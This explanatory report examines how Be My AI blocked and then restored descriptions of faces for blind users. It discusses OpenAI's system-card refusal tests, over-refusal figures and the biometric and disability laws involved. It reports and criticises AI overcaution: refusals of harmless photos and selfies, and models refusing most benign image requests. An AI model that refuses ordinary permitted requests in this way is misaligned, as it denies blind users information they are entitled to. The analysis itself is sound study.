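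Testers also blamed themselves and each other. Kern had written to thank Be My Eyes when the faces appeared, and she wondered whether her message had alerted somebody to a mistake. Martin told the people who had complained about censorship that their ingratitude had made things worse. Nothing suggests that either was right, but the companies had given testers little information.

Testers heard different legal explanations for the blurring. Lane attributed it to a ruling in Connecticut against storing and processing faces. Mosen attributed it to Illinois, and said that everyone was suffering because of one state's concerns. Both had heard that the companies were working on a way to withhold face descriptions only where the law required it. Lane and Mosen were repeating what they had been told, and their accounts do not establish whether either state's law required the restriction.

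### Be My Eyes asks for description without identification

Be My Eyes answered publicly on 18 September, a week after the block began, in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company called OpenAI's privacy considerations legitimate but said that it shared its users' frustration. The blur had blocked both the identification and the description of faces. Be My Eyes wanted only "basic facial and human descriptions", so that blind people could check their own appearance and enjoy family photos and social media. It was not asking for facial identification, which it said raised very complicated legal issues.

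The distinction made the request much easier to grant. But an image that lets a model describe a face also lets it recognise the person, if the person is famous enough. OpenAI would then have to rely on the model not to name people, and would need to test how reliably it withheld names.

Be My Eyes was vaguer about the cause. It said both companies had to follow "an emerging patchwork of national and international laws", but did not name any of them. It warned that it might not be able to enable face description fully in the short term, and said it would work with blindness organisations and regulators.

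It also warned that photos of people "occasionally may not process correctly" and that the app might refuse some images, even though testers had been reporting this failure daily for a week. The company called such failures unintended consequences of its search for a solution. That may be true of the first notice, which mentioned only sensitive content. But the second notice said that the image might contain faces or people, which suggests that by then somebody knew what the filter was catching and had left it on.

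### Testers who accepted a limit

Some testers thought the restriction was reasonable, at least while photos went to a company's servers. In August Martin told the others that the battle was lost and that they should move on. "I'm not comfortable with them storing my face in their database", he wrote, and he thought the others shouldn't be either. He changed his mind after a few days with face descriptions and nearly a week of blocked photos, and by 17 September he was calling the restriction discrimination.

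His worry about storage had some basis. The AppleVis thread *Be My Eyes and privacy* quotes the company's privacy policy as of May 2024, which allowed the outside AI provider to store users' images and use them to train its models. Holger Fiallo proposed describing the face and then deleting the photo. Deletion would address the worry about storage, but it wouldn't stop the model from misjudging a stranger's gender or mood.

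Kern took a position in between. She could understand a company hiding faces while it worked out how to handle a new technology, but rejecting the whole photo seemed extreme to her. Her view is the most persuasive of the testers', because rejecting a photo removed far more information than blurring the faces in it, and it is hard to see how this gave more privacy to people whose faces were already hidden.

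The best evidence for some restriction comes from Redmond, who was glad to have the faces back. He wrote that the app had once given him someone's name without his asking, and that it recognised faces although it was not designed to. He does not say whose name it was, whether it was correct, or whether it appeared in the picture. The model could also pick up names from the conversation. When Redmond jokingly asked whether "this young gentleman, David" was a fine specimen of a man, it replied about "the young man named David". His report shows that a user could hear a name he had not asked for, but it doesn't prove that the model recognised a private person.

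Redmond compared the dispute to the rule that a taxi driver must accept a guide dog even if he does not want an animal in his car. Society had settled that conflict, he wrote, but had not yet decided whether a blind person's right to a description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have his face analysed. The comparison suits a photo taken on a busy street, but not the selfies that Kern and Tree could not get described, because there were no strangers in them.

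## What OpenAI's September 2023 system card refused, measured and left open

On 25 September 2023, six days after Be My AI began describing faces again, OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT. It also published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) for the underlying model, GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V). A system card describes the risks a developer looked for in a model, the tests it ran and the limits it added. This one is the fullest public record of how a developer weighed restrictions on images of people against what blind users wanted.

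### Three kinds of question about people

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse three kinds of request about a person in an image.

| Kind of request | Example | Refusal rate OpenAI reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is this? Do these two photos show the same person? | More than 98% |
| Sensitive traits | How old is he? What race is she? | No figure |
| Ungrounded inferences | Which of these people is more dangerous? | 100% |

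The identity rule stopped GPT-4V from naming strangers and from saying whether two pictures showed the same person. A blind woman with a photo of a friend therefore could not ask it whether he was the man at her door, although Seeing AI had recognised faces that users had enrolled since 2017. OpenAI tested the model on much the same task, picking someone out of one or more pictures using a reference image, so it had some evidence about the ability it was withholding.

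An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that neither the image nor the user's text supports. OpenAI hired outside experts, called red teamers, to look for such problems in early versions of the model. When they asked it to advise a woman in a picture, its answer covered body weight and body positivity. A blind user seems to lose nothing when a model refuses to say who looks dangerous.

Another of OpenAI's examples, "what job does she have?", is less clear-cut. OpenAI wrote that this question typically cannot be answered from a picture. But it can be if the woman is wearing a conductor's uniform, and a blind passenger on a railway platform has a good reason to ask. OpenAI did not say whether a question about someone's mood counted as an ungrounded inference.

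### How OpenAI trained the refusals

Without the summer's blur, OpenAI depended on training to keep names and other forbidden answers out of the model's descriptions.

OpenAI first trained GPT-4V to predict the next word, using a large collection of text and images. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust the model towards answers that human trainers preferred. To strengthen the model's refusal of ungrounded inferences, OpenAI added human-reviewed examples from the red teamers' work to the training data. One example paired a photo of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with the desired reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

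OpenAI did not explain how it trained the model to refuse questions about identity and sensitive traits, but it tested the identity refusals. It used public collections of celebrity photos and pictures of members of Congress, along with photos of employees to represent less public people. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify the people shown, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

The score of zero shows that training had stopped the model from answering, not that it couldn't recognise anyone. In OpenAI's accuracy tests the model had to choose one of five answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%.

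OpenAI also graded the wording of refusals, and counted only concise ones as correct. For ungrounded inferences, the share in the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. Brevity helps someone who has to listen to the whole answer, but OpenAI gave no credit in this test for explaining why a request was refused.

### The missing measurement

All of these refusal tests used requests that OpenAI wanted the model to refuse, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. To find out what users lost through refusals, OpenAI also needed to test harmless requests and count how many the model refused, but the card reports no such count.

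Even a low rate of over-refusal can matter, because harmless requests probably far outnumber forbidden ones. Let p be the share of requests about people that break the rules, r the refusal rate for those requests, and w the rate at which the model wrongly refuses the others. The share of refusals that are mistakes is then:

w(1 − p) / [w(1 − p) + rp]

Suppose that 5% of requests should be refused, and that the model refuses 98% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it would rightly refuse 49 and wrongly refuse 95, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. If it refused only 1% of acceptable requests, about one in six refusals would be a mistake. Both cases fit a refusal score of 98%. The 5%, 10% and 1% figures are invented, since OpenAI published neither the share of requests that should be refused nor the rate of wrongful refusals.

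OpenAI had plenty of data for a better test. By September, Be My AI's testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI had also studied a sample of early users' requests from July and August, and found that 20% asked for a general explanation or description. That 20% included "who is this?" along with questions beginning with "what" and "where", so it does not show how many requests were for a name rather than a description. OpenAI used the sample mainly to find risky requests, such as those about medical conditions or children. It acknowledged that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect".

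The system card contains little evidence about blind users. OpenAI quoted one tester who was told about a menu item that did not exist, and another who was grateful for descriptions of family members, including some who had died. It wrote that errors had become noticeably less frequent and severe during the test, but gave no numbers. It also concluded that Be My AI could meet informational, cultural and employment needs, but did not report whether anyone had found a job more easily or needed less help from sighted people.

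OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), gave an even milder account of what blind users wanted. The company said it had limited ChatGPT's statements about people because the model was not always accurate and should respect privacy. It added that Be My Eyes users valued being able to discuss images that happened to have people in the background, such as someone on television while the user works out the remote control. This need is real, but the announcement left out the testers' repeated requests to know what people looked like.

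### Equal accuracy and the refusal to describe traits

Earlier face-analysis systems had worked worse for some groups than for others, so OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify gender, age and race from public sets of labelled faces. According to the appendix, the model was about equally good at identifying the three traits. The appendix's chart also marks the best and worst results for any one group, a comparison that matters more for judging bias.

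OpenAI argued that even if the model performed equally well for all groups, its answers could harm some people more than others, depending on how someone used them. It had therefore added refusals for "most instances" of requests about people's traits.

The premise is sound, because the harm depends on who receives the model's answers and what they do with them, which accuracy tests don't measure. Suppose a landlord used the model to reject applicants of one race. Equal accuracy across races would not help the people he turned away, and a more accurate model would help him identify them more reliably.

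But the same premise is also a reason not to refuse everyone, and Microsoft had already made an exception for Seeing AI. OpenAI's argument supports a blanket refusal only where the developer cannot tell the landlord from a blind user asking roughly how old a fellow passenger is. That was largely true of ChatGPT but much less true of Be My AI, an app built for blind people.

A better reason for caution is that a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person. The test compared the model's answers with the labels in a data set, which may differ from how the people in the photos would describe themselves. A blind user who repeats a wrong guess about someone's gender may embarrass them both. That risk supports wording the answer tentatively more than it supports refusing to answer.

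### What OpenAI conceded to blind users

OpenAI accepted much of the testers' case. It wrote that they wanted information a sighted person could get "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". The mirror is the stronger comparison, because a user who asks about her own face risks only a mistaken or biased answer. The public space involves other people, but a sighted person there learns what strangers look like without learning their names.

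OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe "features of faces and people" without naming anyone, to give blind users a more equitable experience. OpenAI was promising an accessibility permission like Microsoft's. It did not say whether these features would include age and race, which the model otherwise refused to discuss.

OpenAI also hoped that blind people would "someday" be able to identify others "just like sighted people do". Taken literally, this is a modest goal, because sighted people recognise friends, colleagues and celebrities but cannot learn a stranger's name by looking at them. The comparison supports enrolled-face recognition, and perhaps the naming of public figures, but not searching a database of strangers, a distinction OpenAI did not make.

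In the conclusion, OpenAI asked whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether they should infer gender, race or emotion from images. It then asked whether visually impaired people should "receive special consideration" on these questions for accessibility. Turing, the British mathematician, died in 1954, so privacy is a weak reason for refusing to name him. OpenAI had already partly answered the question about special consideration by promising face descriptions to Be My Eyes.

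Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) had offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public deliberation about AI rules. One suggested topic was whether vision-language models should be allowed to identify people's gender, race, emotion and name. The question did not mention blind people, although a footnote acknowledged that policy questions involving minority groups might require more participants from those groups.

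The grant teams' findings were not binding, and their reports were due on 20 October, nearly four weeks after OpenAI announced image input with the refusals in place. The general lessons in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) are about how to consult people and do not answer the question about images.

One team found that each of its sessions included a few people who strongly opposed restricting what AI assistants could answer, and that majority voting produced results those people strongly disliked. Blind people are a small minority of ChatGPT's users, so a majority vote could go against them in the same way, even if the restriction harmed them far more than it harmed everyone else.

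### Images of people in later system cards

OpenAI tried a different approach with voices the following year. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence but to answer questions about accents tentatively, such as "they sound like they have a British accent". A model could describe someone's apparent age in a photo in the same way. For images, OpenAI reported no risks beyond those in its earlier cards and did not discuss a similar change.

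OpenAI's voice tests for GPT-4o measured both whether the model answered when it should refuse and whether it refused when it should answer. The model was supposed to refuse to identify a speaker by voice, but to name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln's "four score and seven years ago". It refused in 98% of the cases where it should have and answered in 83% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might sometimes wrongly refuse requests about famous quotations. A comparable test for faces would have included requests to describe a smile or a haircut.

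In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published figures for over-refusal on requests that combined text and images, in its system card for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Avoided an unsafe answer | Answered a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 48% |
| o1 | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 | 99% | 31% |

GPT-4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than o1, but it answered only 31% of the harmless requests. OpenAI did not describe those requests. They may have been unusually difficult, since its text tests included harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. Its breakdown of the unsafe image requests covered sexual content and self-harm. The 31% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-4.5 would describe a face, but it does show that a model can score well on safety while refusing most of the harmless requests in a test.

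Two months later, OpenAI (2025) reported tests about people in its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. Both models scored 100% on refusing ordinary requests to identify someone. On adversarial requests, which were designed to get round the rule, o3 scored 95% and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the older o1. On ungrounded inferences, o3 scored 99% on ordinary requests and 92% on adversarial ones.

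The same passage leaves sensitive traits out of the list of refusals. OpenAI may have relaxed that rule or just stopped reporting on it. OpenAI also wrote that it had evaluated over-refusal on image requests, but the results table only has scores for unsafe answers.

OpenAI later introduced different image tests, which in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. None of the six categories is about identifying or describing people, and the tests do not measure over-refusal.

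OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reused the tests but described a promising change in training. OpenAI now trained models to give as much help as its safety rules allowed, a method it called "safe-completions", rather than either to help fully or to refuse outright, as before. Given a photo of a visitor, a model could describe his beard and smile but leave out his name. But OpenAI's examples were biology and cybersecurity, and it did not report whether the method had improved descriptions of people.

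OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats. Blind users may well benefit, but OpenAI gave no separate result for them or for harmless questions about images. Its vision tests still used only forbidden requests, so they could not show whether Astra would describe a user's own face if she asked.

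## Whether biometric and disability law required the restriction

In 2023 Be My Eyes and OpenAI both gave legal reasons for hiding faces; Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported OpenAI's. The laws then in force restricted naming strangers. They probably allowed a company to describe a face, but no court had applied them to a vision-language model, and a company that misjudged them could owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

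### What counts as a face scan in Illinois

The strictest American law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). Before a company collects a "biometric identifier", it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting and why, and obtain a written release. The definition includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. So a company may hold a photograph and tell a blind user that the man in it has brown hair. It is unclear whether the Act restricts the step in between, when the model converts the pixels into numbers.

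In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a federal appeals court in California examined a similar step taken by Facebook. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook computed a list of numbers from his face, compared it with the saved faceprints of the uploader's friends, and deleted it within a fraction of a second. Judge Nelson reasoned that the Act protects everyone, not only a company's customers, and rejected the trial judge's view that it would be absurd to require consent from strangers. Facebook still won, because the court held that, on the evidence, the numbers could not identify Zellmer and so were not a biometric identifier.

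Zellmer had objected that the numbers could predict his age and gender. Nelson replied that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and that adding their age still doesn't identify them. This reasoning is the best judicial support for face description in Illinois, since blind users ask about age and gender, among other things.

GPT-4 is a harder case than Facebook's system, which had no saved faceprint of Zellmer to match with the numbers it computed from his face. GPT-4 could name some public figures, which suggests that the numbers it computed from their faces could identify them. A celebrity's lawyer could argue that this meets Nelson's test even if the app never says the name. In a 2020 case about Apple's Photos app, a federal judge in Illinois held that the Act applies if a scan could identify someone, whether or not the company uses it that way. The argument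 is much weaker for the grandchildren on a holiday card, whom the model had probably never learned to recognise.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the Zellmer decision applies. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that a federal court in California is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts might not follow it. An Illinois federal court reached a compatible result the same month, dismissing a suit over software that X uses to detect nudity. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024), it did so partly because the code the software computed from a photo could not be used to re-identify the man in it. But Sharma, in *MAC Cosmetics Fails to Shake Virtual Try-On Biometric Data Suit*, reported that another judge had refused to dismiss a claim over a make-up preview tool, which the customer said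 had stored a digital map of her face.

The lawsuit closest to Be My AI's situation had just begun when Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, reported on it in 2026. John Adams uploaded a close-up of himself to Google's Gemini and asked for a professional portrait. He says Gemini scanned his face without a written release. If he wins, an app might need a release before it can describe even a selfie. That would still be a poor reason to block selfies, because the app could ask users for a release at sign-up, and the Act has expressly accepted electronic signatures since 2024.

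### Friends' faces on the user's own phone

Recognising an enrolled friend does require a faceprint that can identify him, so the company needs a different defence, such as having no control over the faceprint. That defence worked for Samsung in August 2026. Its photo gallery scans every saved picture for faces, computes a faceprint of each and groups pictures of the same person. Phone owners sued, saying they couldn't switch this off. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that the Act applies only to a company with some control over the data. The owners had not alleged that the faceprints left their phones or that Samsung could read, change or use them.

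The court compared Samsung to a firm that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face. The artist ends up with a portfolio of faces, but the firm doesn't possess it.

Seeing AI recognised faces on the phone by 2019, so this ruling probably protects Microsoft, provided the company has no access to the saved faces. It offers much less protection to Be My AI, which sends photos to a server. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises that a company will need another defence if it receives the data or can still access it. The ruling also binds only federal courts. An Illinois appeals court had reasoned similarly in 2022 about Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking, but the state's supreme court had not settled the question.

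If the company isn't collecting the friend's faceprint, the blind user may be. The Act covers any "private entity", which it defines to include individuals. Read literally, it could require a blind woman to obtain a written release from each of her thirty friends and publish a schedule for deleting their faceprints. A friend seems very unlikely to sue her over this, and these courts didn't need to consider whether the Act applied to users, because the plaintiffs had sued the manufacturers.

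The legal case for the restriction is clearest when an app identifies strangers. Clearview AI built a search engine for faces from photos on the web, and the ACLU of Illinois sued it under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Clearview argued that the First Amendment gave it a right to capture people's faceprints without consent, but the court disagreed. An app that let a blind user search such a database would have the same legal problem, even if she had good reasons for using it.

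### Texas, Connecticut and the GDPR

Texas also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a "record of hand or face geometry" for a commercial purpose. The relevant chapter of its *Business and Commerce Code* has no list of excluded descriptions like the one in Illinois, so in 2023 a cautious lawyer had less support for allowing face descriptions. Since 1 January 2026, the chapter has exempted the processing of biometric identifiers involved in offering an AI system, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. That exemption fits face description well but does not cover recognising friends. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

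The Connecticut explanation that Andy Lane passed on to other testers may refer to the state's data privacy law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, days before Buckley found Riccobono's face blurred on stage. But that law counted data generated from a photograph as biometric only if the company had generated the data to identify someone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, works in a similar way. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless the person gives explicit consent or another exception applies. A model that mentions a beard and a smile is not doing this. The article also protects information about race and health, however it was obtained. If an app tells its user that the woman opposite is Black or uses a wheelchair, it may be processing sensitive data even without computing a faceprint.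 The GDPR therefore gave OpenAI a better reason to withhold sensitive traits than to blur whole faces.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity by individuals, which should cover a blind woman who keeps her friends' faceprints on her phone and uses them at home. The exemption is less certain to apply in the street, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that a home security camera pointed partly at a public path did not qualify. It does not cover a company that processes the faces for her.

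### The EU AI Act

The AI Act could not have required the 2023 blurring, because it entered into force only in August 2024. It draws finer distinctions about faces than the other three laws. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's, because it includes data that cannot identify anyone.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* counts concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not reporting that the person is smiling. An app could therefore tell a blind teacher that a pupil is frowning and leave her to decide whether he is upset or thinking.

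The medical exception may let Be My AI go further. The European Commission's guidelines give accessibility for blind or deaf people as an example of a permitted medical use, and a footnote adds that such systems could help employees and pupils understand their colleagues' emotions. But the guidelines limit "therapeutic" uses to certified medical devices, which general image-describing apps usually are not. It is unclear whether Be My AI would need certification to tell an office worker that her manager looks annoyed. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the exception more narrowly or more generously.

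A separate ban covers biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups by their bodies or behaviour. A system may not use someone's face to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover age or gender. The Commission also permits sorting by skin or eye colour, and it does not count clothes or accessories as biometric. An app can thus mention dark skin or a cross on a necklace, but it may breach the ban if it adds that the person is Black or Christian. Its maker could argue, though no court has tested the argument, that the ban applies to systems whose objective is to infer such traits and that a general description has no such objective.

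These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education, and categorisation by sensitive traits where the ban doesn't cover it, but classes both as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed them to 2 December 2027. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must also tell the people exposed to it, a duty that VdA, a Portuguese law firm, treats separately from the postponed ones. The Act doesn't impose this duty on someone using an app for personal, non-professional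 purposes, so a blind person using one socially at home need not tell her guests.

Enrolled-face recognition may also be high-risk. The Act puts "remote biometric identification" in that category, and defines it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. A friend who poses for five pictures is actively involved that day, but not when the app recognizes him across a restaurant a month later. However, the Act's preamble justifies the strict treatment by the large numbers of people such systems can scan, and an app that recognizes thirty friends on one phone works at a much smaller scale than cameras in a metro station.

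The table shows the legal position in late 2026. "Settled" means that the law's wording or an appeals court ruling answers the question, at least for now.

| Law | Describing a face | Recognising enrolled faces on the user's phone | Naming strangers from a company's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Probably lawful; disputed where the model could recognise the person | Settled in federal court for a maker with no control of the data; user's own duties undecided | Settled: needs a written release |
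| Texas law | Probably exempt since January 2026 | Undecided whether the maker "captures" the face | Settled: needs notice and consent |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Hair or a smile is outside it; race or health may be inside | Probably exempt at home; less clear in public | Settled: needs explicit consent or another exception |
| EU AI Act | Settled for a smile; disputed for race and for emotion at work | Undecided whether it is high-risk | High-risk from December 2027; databases from untargeted scraping already banned |

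### Duties to disabled users

Disability law might have given the companies a reason to relax the restriction. The strongest American argument rests on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when disabled customers need them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. In 2001 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to require the PGA Tour to let Casey Martin, a disabled golfer, ride in a cart although other players had to walk. A blind user could likewise ask OpenAI for an exception to a policy against describing faces.

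A blind user who sued OpenAI would first have to show that the Americans with Disabilities Act applies, because American courts disagree about whether it covers a business with no physical premises. OpenAI could then point to the regulations under the Act, which don't require a business to stock special goods for disabled people or supply personal devices such as prescription glasses. A bookshop, for example, has to admit a blind customer's guide dog but doesn't have to sell books in Braille. It is debatable whether describing a face is more like admitting the dog or stocking the Braille book. The user has the stronger argument where the model can already produce the description and the company has switched it off, since she is then asking for a change of policy rather than a new product.

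The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to a list of products and services that includes smartphones, computers, e-readers, banking and online shops. It mainly concerns whether disabled people can operate them, so a shop's website, for example, must work with a screen reader. AI assistants are not on the list as such, and a duty to make an app's buttons readable is much narrower than a duty to answer a question about a stranger's face.

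The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is broader, but it binds governments rather than companies, committing them to promote access to information and new technology. The EU has joined the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it. A blind European could use it to argue for a generous reading of EU law, but could not sue OpenAI directly under it.

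No court appears to have held that any of these three laws obliges an AI provider to describe people.

### Why a company might hold back further than the law demands

A company that described faces in 2023 therefore risked a lawsuit, while one that refused risked little more than complaints. Nobody sued under the Illinois law for nearly ten years after it passed, but *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (Ferrero, 2025) reports several thousand suits since 2018. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 over a feature that suggested names for faces in photos, and Google paid $100 million over a similar one, according to Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit*. These cases concerned software that grouped or named faces, and the companies settled without a final ruling on liability. The settlements are therefore weak evidence that describing a smile is illegal, though they do suggest how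 much a long dispute over it might cost.

The Illinois law sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and plaintiffs need not prove harm beyond the violation itself. If 100,000 Illinois residents appeared in users' photos and a court found one negligent violation for each, the company would owe $100 million. In February 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted separately, so ten photos of each person could have raised the total to $1 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for the same method of collection, and Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* reports that the Seventh Circuit has applied the limit to older cases too.

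Even a 5% chance of losing $100 million is an expected cost of $5 million, though the 5% and the 100,000 people are invented figures. Be My AI was free to its users, so describing faces brought in no fees to offset that cost. OpenAI also had a particular reason to be nervous, because it was already facing a suit under the Illinois law over images collected for training, as ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* noted in July 2023.

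The largest settlements came too late to influence the blur. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in July 2024. *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by Loevy, a law firm that is suing Google, says Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in 2025 to resolve claims that included the capture of face geometry. But Texas had sued both companies in 2022, so OpenAI's lawyers would have known the state was willing to go to court.

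Fear of lawsuits explains a restriction limited to Illinois and Texas better than a worldwide one. MLex reports that, according to plaintiffs in another case, Meta switched off Messenger's face-tracking filters in only those two states in 2022. Be My AI's testers in Ireland and New Zealand also lost face descriptions. Caution about the GDPR, or the difficulty of telling where a photo was taken, may partly explain this. But the app began describing faces again in September 2023, although these laws had not changed. Microsoft's Seeing AI had been estimating strangers' ages since 2017.

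## The return of face description, and special permissions for accessibility apps

Be My AI began describing people again on the morning of 19 September 2023, the day after Be My Eyes published its statement about blurred faces. Testers noticed the change before anyone explained it. Three years later, OpenAI's written rules leave room for describing a face but do not mention blind users.

### How the faces came back

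At 10:25 that morning, a tester called Indra reported on AppleVis that the app had described two photos with people in them, and asked other testers to check. Andy Lane replied within half an hour that Be My Eyes seemed to "have a bypass with open AI". Two more testers confirmed that day that the app worked with their photos too.

The fix probably happened on a server rather than in the app. Be My Eyes had released version 5.0.1 by the day before, and Indra had found that it still failed on photos of people. Redmond noticed that the company also updated its privacy policy that morning, though the update seemed to him unrelated to faces. When he asked the chief executive what had happened, he learned only that face description was currently working.

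Be My Eyes opened the tool to the public six days later. Lane (2023) announced the release on AppleVis in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, and another tester added that 10% of the app's users would gain access each day.

Some of the restored descriptions contained very little about faces. Indra's example covered five people outside a restaurant at night, with their clothes, a teal headscarf and the neon sign behind them, but no facial features. Redmond's example, of a young man beside a lake, included the word on his T-shirt but nothing about his face. The model could describe faces in more detail. Martin had received a description of a boy's short hair, warm smile and cheerful expression when a photo got past the September block.

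Be My Eyes told users on its help page, *Using Be My AI*, that the tool could describe pictures containing faces but "cannot identify the people in the picture or give you detailed information about them". The company did not define "detailed".

Users in Illinois got no face descriptions. Be My Eyes believed that its descriptions did not break the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, but said it was being cautious to protect the service for the millions of blind people elsewhere. Blind people in Illinois therefore went without a feature the company thought was legal, so that a lawsuit could not endanger everyone else's access. The help page is undated, but it calls the 2008 Act 15 years old, so the passage probably dates from 2023 and the block may have ended since.

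Other refusals continued. On 1 October, Michael asked on Lane's thread whether anyone was fixing the way the app marked material as sensitive. Lane said that nobody involved opposed a solution, but that it would take time because the companies had to decide what the app should never describe.

Testers also disagreed about tact. Troy had read that the app called somebody's hair "dirty", and thought this could offend people. Lane answered that a blind man getting ready for work needs to hear about the stain on his shirt, and that a tool for describing the world should be "accurate not political". Lane is surely right about descriptions of a user's own appearance.

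### Whether ChatGPT answered differently

ChatGPT did not yet accept images on 19 September, so nobody could test it with the same photo. When OpenAI began releasing image input on 25 September, it restricted what ChatGPT could say about people but promised face descriptions for Be My Eyes. OpenAI therefore intended the two products to behave differently, but that is weak evidence of what users actually heard. A proper comparison would require testing both products with the same photos and questions.

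On 13 September an AppleVis user reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had refused to describe a photo of him that Be My AI had described two days earlier. One photo is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the limits depended on the product as well as the model.

Neither OpenAI nor Be My Eyes appears to have said whether Lane's "bypass" involved a special agreement, a filter switched off for the app or a new instruction that OpenAI accepted from it. It is also unclear whether the permission covered age and race, or whether it still exists. Mosen wrote in *Visual description via AI, the promise and the problem* that Envision was testing the same technology on its smart glasses in 2023. OpenAI named only Be My Eyes in its promise, and it is unknown whether Envision got the same terms.

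### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier, now contain most of its rules on images of people. The right-hand column gives a question or use that each rule would probably exclude.

| What OpenAI forbids | Document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using image input "to assist in identifying a person" | Service terms | "Which girl in this class photo is my daughter?" |
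| Using it to "solicit or infer private or sensitive information about a person" | Service terms | "Does she look ill?" |
| "Facial recognition databases without data subject consent" | Usage policies | An app that searches strangers' faces |
| "Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Usage policies | Glasses that name passers-by |
| Classifying people by personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes" | Usage policies | "What race is he?" |
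| Inferring emotions at work or in education, "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons" | Usage policies | "Is this pupil upset?" |

None of these rules clearly forbids describing someone's hair or smile, whoever is asking, but none requires the model to answer, so a user who follows them all can still be refused.

The rules are stricter on recognizing enrolled faces. OpenAI forbids face databases built without consent, which seems to leave room for a database of consenting friends. But its service terms also ban helping to identify a person, with no exception for consent, so a blind user who gave ChatGPT a reference photo of a willing friend would still break them.

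Neither document mentions accessibility. The usage policies do let OpenAI grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners for uses that benefit society. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and it may require written terms. The only example given concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so the developer of an app for blind people would have to infer that they could apply under the same clause.

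OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". If models follow that advice when they refuse a request, blind users may find it easier to tell whether a rule or a bad photo was the cause. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a larger revision on 29 October, which reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. These two values can conflict when a blind user asks about a face.

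### One request and a contract with an app

Suppose the blind woman from the kitchen table asks an AI to describe her daughter's face in a photo taken at the beach. She already knows who is in the picture and does not want a name. The model cannot check that the girl is her daughter, but a description of freckles and a gap between the front teeth would be the same whoever the girl is. A developer that refuses such requests by default can still give accessibility apps a permission that allows hers.

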